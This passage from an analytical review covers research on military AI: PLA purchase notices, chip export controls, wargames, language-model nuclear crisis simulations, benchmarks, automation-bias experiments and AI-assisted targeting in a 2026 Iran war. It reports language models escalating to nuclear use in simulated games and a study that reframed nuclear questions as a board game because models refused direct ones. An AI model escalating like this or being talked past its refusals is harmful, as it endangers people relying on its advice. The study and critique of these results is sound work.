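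The 2021 study also found that most suppliers of AI equipment were private companies founded after 2010. The "emerging" suppliers in the 2025 report were therefore already selling to the PLA in 2020, and the larger sample mainly confirms that they stayed. The PLA's purchases seem to have changed more than its suppliers. Of the seven kinds of system in the older study, the PLA bought command systems and targeting software least often, but requests for both appear repeatedly in the notices from 2023 and 2024. This may reflect a real change in priorities, but the older study looked at contracts while the newer evidence consists of requests, and nobody has counted the two in the same way.

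### What the PLA asks for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines the earlier stage of purchasing, when the PLA invites offers. The researchers used the same filter to find more than 9,000 AI-related notices of this kind from 2023 and 2024. They used GPT-4.1-mini to translate the notices into English, then read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese. The report covers command, intelligence, surveillance, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and mostly leaves robots, drones and chips for later papers.

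Some of the requests are very specific. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of fake video, audio and images drawn from material in at least ten languages, with tools to swap faces in videos. Others were for software to predict unrest from news and social media, or to pick out submarines from sonar recordings. One was for a security system with over 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses.

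Most budgets were small and most deadlines short, often three to six months. The authors found no request for a major weapon system, and they conclude that the PLA is running many cheap trials and expects some to fail. That seems the most natural reading, though the PLA may also be choosing not to advertise its larger purchases.

Probasco and colleagues decided against counting requests by purpose, such as targeting or surveillance. Many requests were too vague to classify or fell under several headings, and they thought a table would mislead. It was an honest choice, but it makes their main claims hard to check. When they write that the PLA shows a "persistent focus" on watching the seas, a reader can't tell whether that means 50 requests or 500. Readers can't look the requests up either, because the notices are no longer online and the researchers left out references to individual documents,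 which they considered sensitive. They do invite people with questions to write to them.

CSET's researchers acknowledge that classifying the requests required judgment. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean "object", so a request about "space targets" may concern tracking satellites rather than attacking them. In the space requests, they also could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital calculations, and they "erred on the side of inclusion". The naval requests include forecasts of tides, fog and water temperature, which help navies hunt submarines but also help fishermen. The researchers assume a military purpose because the PLA was the buyer.

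Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA wants decision-support systems partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgment. This explanation rests on Bresnick's earlier writing about Chinese military debates, not on the purchase requests. It may well be right, but the 9,000 requests can't confirm it, because an army that trusted its officers might order the same software.

### From a tender to a working weapon

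A purchase request shows that a PLA office wanted something and was willing to spend money on it, and an award shows that a supplier agreed to provide it. Neither shows that the product worked or that any unit uses it. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that the requests in their data "do not reveal" whether workable products followed, and they treat the PLA's actual use of AI as a separate subject.

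The missing secret contracts are a bigger problem. The awards with prices come to about $270 million a year, while McFaul and colleagues put total Chinese military spending at several hundred billion dollars a year. The public notices account for roughly a thousandth of the budget and almost certainly understate how much AI the PLA buys. More importantly, the secret purchases probably differ in kind from the public ones. The PLA has traditionally bought major weapons from state-owned companies without open bidding, so the most capable systems are the least likely to appear in the public notices.

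Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes its requests partly to find suppliers outside the traditional defense industry, which affects how to interpret the main finding of the 2025 report. If they are right, newcomers' share of all military AI work must be smaller than their share of these public contracts. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that the data are not representative. They also cite Yoram Evron, a scholar of Chinese arms procurement, who argued in 2021 that Beijing's efforts to open the system to civilian companies had had limited success. The new data don't refute him, because newcomers could win many small contracts even if the system still reserves the big ones for insiders.

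Most of the notices are probably genuine, though a few might be meant to mislead. Faking thousands of small orders, complete with prices and losing bidders, would take a lot of work for little gain, and many of the requests are for mundane items like gate cameras.

Other groups have looked at similar records, mostly to learn whether the PLA still obtains American AI chips. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records for the data company WireScreen and traced a network of 374 companies. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* noted that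 one cybersecurity unit wanted Nvidia servers to run a password-cracking program. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of notices over six months in 2025 calling for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

These studies make it very unlikely that CSET misread the general picture. They don't solve the problem of missing evidence, because they too rely on what Chinese institutions chose to publish. Checking one another's work is also difficult. When Jamestown gave its findings to Reuters before publication, Reuters found its own evidence that PLA affiliates wanted and used chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

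C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American chips, enough to fill seven ordinary AI servers, for $1.7 million. The true number is surely higher, since buyers often bury chips inside larger orders, but the confirmed total is tiny compared with the number of chips in the clusters that train leading models.

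Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, draws a different conclusion about what the PLA needs. He says that China's military "simply can't rely" on American chips, for security reasons, and doesn't need them. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in that argument. McFaul and Bresnick of CSET answered it in April 2026. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA laboratory that asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025, years after the United States had restricted such exports. In July 2024 another unit wanted time on a supercomputer and required its supplier to offer Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick concede that many notices insist on domestic technology and that they can't tell how widely the PLA uses American chips. Huang is therefore wrong that the PLA has no interest in American chips, though he may be right that it could manage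 without them.

McFaul and Bresnick also argue that restricting chips would eventually slow the PLA by slowing the Chinese companies whose models it wants. The PLA asks for systems built on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which trained many of their models on American chips. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation and image comparison, and another wanted one to command groups of unmanned vehicles. This is probably the stronger case for controls, because 16 chips are easier to smuggle than the many thousands needed to train a leading model. The notices show that the PLA wants Chinese models, but the claim that chip controls hold Chinese companies back needs evidence from elsewhere.

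### How the 2025 report traveled

The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive on the 2025 report. In CSET's summary of that article, *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Bresnick worries about a "sledgehammer approach" to Chinese institutions, which he says has momentum in Washington "because it's easy". The report likewise warns that blanket restrictions on working with Chinese universities could damage American science. The trade publication Inside AI Policy covered the findings on September 5, according to CSET's *New players in China’s AI sector spur concern over ‘military-civilian fusion’* (2025). Defense One also covered them, as did the Indian newspaper Daily Excelsior, whose article *China’s deepening civilian, military AI ties pose challenge to US* quoted the authors' warning about hard trade-offs.

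CSET's researchers stated their findings more confidently outside the report than in it. In the report, McFaul and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the government's fusion policy had caused the pattern they found. By October, McFaul and Bresnick were writing in *Foreign Policy* that their data left "little doubt" that military-civil fusion was "a reality". CSET chose that passage for its annual report, where it also tells donors and other readers that it uses the PLA's contracting records "to assess what China is going to do before they do it". The Wish List does not claim that the records can do this, and it could not establish whether the PLA had adopted anything it had asked for.

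CSET based a conference, "China's AI Leap", partly on the report. The keynote speaker was Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, according to CSET, which posted a recording of the public event. His appearance shows that the subject mattered to the committee and that CSET had access to its chairman, but not that the report changed anyone's mind. On universities, at least, Congress had begun to act before CSET published the report. The committee had released its own study of how federally funded research helped China's military in September 2024, a year earlier, and McFaul and colleagues cite it. The University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University after that study, and Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua.

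Academics also cite the work. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, calls CSET's review of PLA requests "unusually direct evidence" of what the military's AI investments look like in practice. The description is fair when the review is compared with speeches and doctrine, the usual sources on the subject.

CSET's largest claim for the 2025 report is that it "informed congressional oversight efforts" on exports of advanced chips to China. The annual report cites no hearing, letter or staff member in support, so readers can't trace the claim from there. The claim is also slightly odd, because the 2025 report is about Chinese suppliers and contains little about American chips. Its authors may have informed Congress in other ways. In December 2025 Bresnick and McFaul published an article in *The Hill* about the PLA's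 wish for Nvidia chips, and CSET says its experts regularly brief decision-makers. If the authors discussed chips in such briefings, "informed" could be quite accurate even though there is no public record. It could also mean that a committee that already wanted tighter controls asked for evidence and got it.

The clearest public attempt to reach Congress came the following spring, when McFaul and Bresnick timed their April post on PLA chip requests to a House Foreign Affairs Committee session on April 22, 2026. The committee was to discuss a package of bills to tighten chip restrictions. The previous December, the Trump administration had opened a way to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the opposite of what the CSET researchers thought wise. McFaul and Bresnick declined to assess any particular bill but urged Congress not to treat inaction as the safe course. Congress had dozens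 of related measures before it at that point and had passed none.

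## Wargames, language-model simulations and survey experiments

Many questions about military AI concern events that have not happened, such as whether a crisis between nuclear powers would escalate faster if both sides used AI, or whether an officer under pressure would follow a machine's bad advice. Two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, so researchers have no cases to study and must create their own evidence. Some run wargames, in which they put people in an invented crisis and watch what they decide. Others run simulations in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the governments, or survey experiments in which they give hundreds of people a small task and vary the advice they receive.

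### Games with human players

A wargame starts with a scenario that sets out the dispute, the forces on each side and the latest incident. The organizers divide players into teams and give them roles, such as defense minister. Each team reads a briefing, debates what to do and submits its orders. A control team works out the consequences and writes the next briefing, and this repeats for a set number of turns. Afterwards the players explain their choices in a debriefing. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) distinguish games that train people from games that try to answer a question. They consider the debriefing essential, because a game that runs only once or twice can show how people reason but not how often they would make a given choice.

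RAND runs games in a format it calls "Day After". *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three such games, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet over two turns. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The games were mainly meant to give officials practice with the problem, so they were closer to training than to research.

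An earlier RAND series used the same format for a cyber crisis driven by AI. The players in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) thought that a good response depended on preparation before the crisis. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan. A biological scenario in the same series (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) produced another list of capabilities, including early warning systems and more intelligence work. These recommendations are sensible, but people who have just struggled through an invented disaster will nearly always wish they had prepared for it, so the lists are better evidence of what officials feel they lack than of what would work.

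CSIS has used games to study escalation more directly. Its *Algorithmic Stability* concludes that the balance of AI capabilities between two rivals probably won't change how much risk of escalation leaders perceive, though it will change which responses they choose. This finding concerns perceived risk, and the actual risk could rise without players noticing, for instance if both sides' software reacted faster than they expected.

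Players are rarely the people they represent. A reporter took part in a game at Stanford's Hoover Institution about a Taiwan crisis in which an AI-enabled defensive system threatened to drive events out of control. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, political staffers and China specialists in Washington played the senior Chinese commanders. The game could only show what Americans think Chinese generals would do, even if the players knew a great deal about China. RAND's European games did better on this point because officials played officials, but even a real minister loses nothing by making a bad decision in a game.

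League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, make broader criticisms in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They write that most of the games they have reviewed that claim to test hypotheses had too few runs and controls to do so. Players' backgrounds and moods vary, and a game encourages them to act where real leaders might wait. Even a well-funded program could not afford to run enough games to average out these effects.

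That cost is one reason to use language models as players. In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) gave the same Taiwan crisis to a committee of people and to an unmodified GPT-4. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) tested an AI opponent in a game about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. Other researchers have run games with no human players.

### When models play the governments

Two studies from 2024 shaped this work. In one of them, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented countries. Their options ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated early on, sometimes suddenly and with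 little warning. Peaceful actions were still more common, and nuclear strikes were rare.

The other study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared models with people, which most later studies do not. It gave models a two-move game about a US–China conflict that national security experts had already played. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the models' aggressiveness depended on the model and on whether the researchers simulated a discussion among the players or simply asked for the team's decision. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background. Later papers often cite the study as showing that models are more aggressive than experts, without mentioning how much the result depended on the setup.

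The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

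On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, picking from 30 options described only in words. The options ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne also built in accidents, giving any action at a nuclear level a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more extreme than the one the model chose. The opponent could not tell when this was an accident.

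The table shows how often each model reached or exceeded a given level. Each model appeared 14 times in the tournament, with games against itself counted twice.

| Model | Nuclear warning | Limited nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

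In 95 percent of games, or 20 of the 21, at least one side reached limited nuclear use or a higher option on the escalation ladder. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but two of the higher options are threats to attack cities, which a model can make without firing a weapon. Payne reports three strategic threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Even if those came from three separate games in which no weapon was ever used, 17 of the 21 games would still have involved nuclear use.

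Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of accidents. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 escalated and won more often when the game had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of limited nuclear use in 17 percent of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level in every game and won three-quarters of them. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training on human ratings made the model restrained until defeat looks certain, but admits that nobody outside the company can confirm this.

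The deadline games also had different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, some of which strongly encouraged nuclear use. One prompt included the line "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". The scenario about a race for mineral deposits is a fairer test because its prompt didn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still reached the level of limited nuclear use in both of its games in that scenario, which supports Payne, though two games are very few. The mineral race was also winner-take-all, so the stakes may have mattered as much as the deadline.

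The scoring is a more serious problem. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats of strategic attack counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A model that held back would therefore lose ground to one that didn't. Payne takes GPT-5.2's early defeats as evidence that nuclear superiority is worthless without the will to use it, but the scoring alone would produce much of that result. The scoring may also help explain why no model made concessions, since both it and the prompts penalized them.

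Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting primed the models, by pointing out that each model played both countries and that the three behaved very differently when given the same material. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that any of them would escalate as readily under rules that rewarded restraint.

League and Dawson have tried something close to that. In their game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, AI players that set their own goals found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. The evidence is thin because they ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson say they don't know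 which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, varying the goals and the menu separately, which would settle an important question at little cost.

Panda and Reddie suggest that the models behave this way because of their training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. This material contains much less about how leaders accept defeat or end a war. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why League and Dawson's players backed away from war until somebody gave them a goal.

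The critics agree that games between models tell us about models and very little about how people would fight a war. Payne would probably accept most of that. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) calls its scenarios deliberately artificial and says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. It justifies the research on the grounds that models already advise human strategists and will soon play a part in lower-level combat decisions. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a study of how models cooperate and communicate, likewise disclaims any direct match between models and human leaders.

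Payne's games include no person who can read a model's recommendation and reject it, so they don't test the situation that matters if the concern is advice. All three companies have also since replaced the models used in the games, as Payne expected.

Public accounts of the study describe some of its figures differently from the paper. The King's College London press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, says that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios, but the paper gives that figure for nuclear use. Payne's article and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) both say that opponents backed down only 25 percent of the time after a tactical nuclear strike. In the paper, 25 percent is the rate for all nuclear-level actions, including warnings, and the rate once a side had reached the level of nuclear use is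 18 percent.

### Asking models the same question many times

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers can put to any model. It doesn't reproduce the back-and-forth of a crisis, but it allows far more repetition than 21 games do. CSIS and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, have built two foreign policy benchmarks.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers swapped different countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions. The models differed most on escalation, where Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended force far more often than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A larger version of the same Llama model was much more cautious.

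The choice of options also affected the advice. When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. When it could also recommend threatening force, it usually did. A developer could therefore change the advice a commander receives by leaving out an option, without changing the model.

The models' advice also varied by country. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, which covers a later version with eight models, reports that all eight recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. Jensen and colleagues suggest that a country's form of government may explain the pattern. They first say they can draw no strong conclusions about this, but later describe a "strong correlation". India, a democracy, fits the explanation poorly. When models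 had only two options, none recommended force to India more than half the time, and the same was true for China and Russia.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer benchmark, which has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the framing to get 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, which gave about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

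Models chose one of the two nuclear options at rates ranging from 8 percent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, from another Chinese developer. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 percent of its answers, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and a nuclear strike was possible raised the rate for three models.

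That 1.9 percent and Payne's 95 percent measure different things. Payne counts a game if either side crosses the line on any turn, and some games ran to 40 turns, while each benchmark answer is a single decision. The gap is so wide that the rules of Payne's game probably also account for part of it. Both studies included GPT-5.2, so somebody could test this by giving the model positions from the games as single questions.

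When each question was repeated, all five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, so someone who asks a model twice what to do in a nuclear crisis may get different advice. Language may also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike much less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. That study presented the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use.

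Neither CSIS benchmark compares the models' answers with people's. Military officers reviewed some of the nuclear scenarios and judged them valid, but nobody has reported how officers would answer them. Jensen and colleagues say that there are no correct answers to grade against, and acknowledge that advising North Korea differently from France might be good strategy. The benchmarks can show that a model is inconsistent or differs from other models, but not that its advice is too aggressive.

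CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* urges governments to test models routinely and offers its own benchmark as a standard. CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* asks the Trump administration to add foreign policy tests to its AI Action Plan. These requests don't show that any agency has adopted the tests. Scale AI stands to gain if governments buy more testing.

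Official policy on nuclear weapons and AI has changed, but largely before this research. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China and the United States said so together in 2024. Their joint statement came more than a year before Payne's paper, so the paper can't have prompted it.

### Testing whether people trust machines too much

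Nearly every policy on military AI relies on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine, would weaken that safeguard. Survey experiments can measure this bias directly. Researchers give people a task with a right answer, record their answers, show them advice that is sometimes wrong and see who changes their answer. Because researchers assign the advice at random, differences between the groups should come from the advice.

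*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest such study on a military task, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only people in cities. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden.

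In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst. They read either that the adviser had completed extensive testing and training or that this was still under way. They could then keep their first answer or switch, and they switched more often when told the adviser was well tested. Over-trust in AI varied nonlinearly with knowledge of it, and people who knew a little about AI were more likely to over-trust it than people who knew a lot.

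Soldiers might behave differently from members of the public, who don't choose targets. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Kahn works at CSET and Samotin at West Point.

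| Measure | Young, university-educated public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The two lower rows cover easier rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer. They include both good and bad advice, so they understate how often participants followed bad advice. In a separate analysis of rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

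Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are better at judging when to trust AI, possibly because of their training. Guessing may be a simpler explanation. The practice score of 52 percent is about what chance would produce with only two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

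The groups differed in other ways. The public respondents answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were all at an American academy and mostly men, while the public respondents came from nine countries and were mostly women. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is fair, but the second is harder to accept because the study attributes some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the three years between the surveys.

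It is also unclear how much of this is specific to AI. Cadets switched answers 6.5 percent of the time after advice from AI and 6.1 percent after advice from a human analyst, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The matched public sample showed a similarly small gap. The cadets responded more to whether the adviser was said to be well tested. That is reasonable, but it means a supplier could mislead them by exaggerating its testing.

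The bottom row of the table deserves more attention. Both groups ignored correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that military training would reduce this, but the cadets did no better than the public. As a real example of the danger, they cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew overrode it. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, though, because it can't separate distrust of the machine from people's confidence in their own first answer.

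Cadets resemble working officers more closely than the public does, but they are students, and a survey that took a median of 12 minutes for a little course credit is very unlike combat. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with sergeants and experienced officers. They also point out that the design misses errors in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An operator who watches a screen for hours might be more prone to such errors than to those the experiment measured.

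Automation bias appears in official texts. The declaration on responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in 2023 calls on states to train personnel to reduce it, and a draft from the CCW talks in May 2025 calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. Neither passage cites a study. The idea was familiar from research on automation in other fields, including medicine, long before Horowitz and Kahn tested it on a military task, so diplomats could have taken it from many sources. The experiments would matter more when armed forces decide what the training should contain. The West Point results suggest that a course that only warns officers not to trust AI would address the rarer of the two mistakes.

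## Advice on adopting and limiting military AI

Few of the research groups that advise governments on military AI want armed forces to give it up. They disagree about which danger is greatest: that the US military adopts AI too slowly, that commanders rely on it too much, that contractors escape scrutiny, or that nobody knows how the models will behave in war. The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, offers a way to compare their advice. American forces used the Maven Smart System to select targets on an unprecedented scale. On the first day, an apparently American missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab.

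### Maven in Iran and the strike on Minab

Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in the war on Iran to identify priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). By then Maven, which Palantir supplies, also included Anthropic's language model Claude. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the two together to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

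The software could apparently handle many more targets. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) cites an intelligence official who said that image recognition raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that Claude raised it to 5,000. If these figures are comparable, Central Command could have checked targets more slowly for most of the campaign without striking fewer, though it had the least room to do so on the first day.

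The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was once inside the base, until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website. According to Just Security, the naval buildings on the same block were lawful targets, so the legal dispute is about the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed, while Steckler puts the number of children and teachers killed at more than 175.

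WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the military's preliminary findings, who said in March that Central Command had relied on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Press accounts differ on why nobody corrected the data. The Decoder summarizes a Los Angeles Times account in which an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not exchange information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three people told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development software displayed alerts. Both accounts could be true, but they call for different remedies.

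Nobody has established publicly whether AI contributed. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir may be right, because an outdated record would also mislead people working without AI. But software can work as designed and still let a small staff approve targets faster than they can examine them. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) cites press reports, based on US officials, that blame over-reliance on AI, old intelligence and ignored warnings. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

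The legal question is also open. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says that his forces follow those laws "to a T".

### The case for moving faster

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer and a scholar at the AI policy group GovAI, wrote his paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He fears that the United States will enter its next major war before its forces have learned to use AI. He sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, weak industry, testing, fitting new systems into units, and human approval of decisions. Drones are his main example, though he thinks most of the obstacles also apply to software.

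Steckler's evidence comes from interviews, past programs and his own service. In 2014 the Army began to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The drones took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle, so some units left them behind when they went to war. The Army continued the program until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the idea. Under a later program, Replicator, the Pentagon promised thousands of cheap drones within two years but had delivered only hundreds by August 2025. Most were a model that cost about $100,000, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

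The Army adopted the Shadow and then couldn't give it up, which makes it odd evidence that adoption is slow. It better supports Steckler's advice to discard failures quickly and let soldiers report bad equipment anonymously. He also wants the military to train technical experts to fight as well as to work at headquarters, and to buy from small firms, including foreign ones.

*Outpaced*, by Katherine Carroll, is one of two CSET reports from 2026 on particular delays. It examines the security approval that federal software needs before anyone may use it. Carroll looks at the laws and competing incentives behind the procedure to explain why more than a decade of reform has not sped it up. She quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because software fixes sat "on the shelf" awaiting approval. If true, this contradicts the usual assumption that caution protects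 civilians, but it is one person's belief, taken from a podcast.

CSET's *Coalition Operations*, by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn, looks at how allies could use systems like Maven together. Such software could give them a shared map of the battlefield, help them agree on targets, speed up decisions about which secrets to share, and translate. For these four uses, the report concludes that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic. NATO's version of Maven won full security approval in a year, whereas approval on US networks can take 18 months, though the usual gap may be smaller because this compares a quick case with a slow one. Some allied governments also face protests at home over deals with American suppliers, and Washington's recent actions against Anthropic have added to doubts about those suppliers' reliability. One of the report's four recommendations is to build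 confidence in the software that matches what it can do.

Kane and Chaudhry object that adopting models too quickly can be self-defeating, because operators will learn to distrust a model if nobody has identified how it fails, and will then stop using it. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the demand for speed and also called for reliable systems, but it named no office to ensure reliability and directed no money to that work.

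Steckler largely agrees, so his position is more moderate than the official one. He criticizes the Pentagon for cutting its testing office's staff by nearly three-quarters in 2025, and he describes a Navy captain who put off an AI software update while fighting the Houthis in 2024 because of doubts about using it in combat. Proper testing would probably have got the update installed sooner. Human approval is a harder case because it does cause delays. Pilots reported waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Steckler would still keep people in charge of decisions that put civilians at risk.

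The Los Angeles Times account of Minab supports the case for approving software faster. If the analyst's note sat in a system with no link to the target list, better software might have brought it to someone's attention. But on CNN's account, the warnings had already reached the targeting staff, so faster approvals would not have helped.

### Conditions for commanders

CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (April 2025) advises commanders who have the software on when to rely on it. It tells them to consider the system's scope, its data, and how people work with it. In a hypothetical example, a decision-support system recommends a strike on a warehouse in a port because the building appears to hold missiles.

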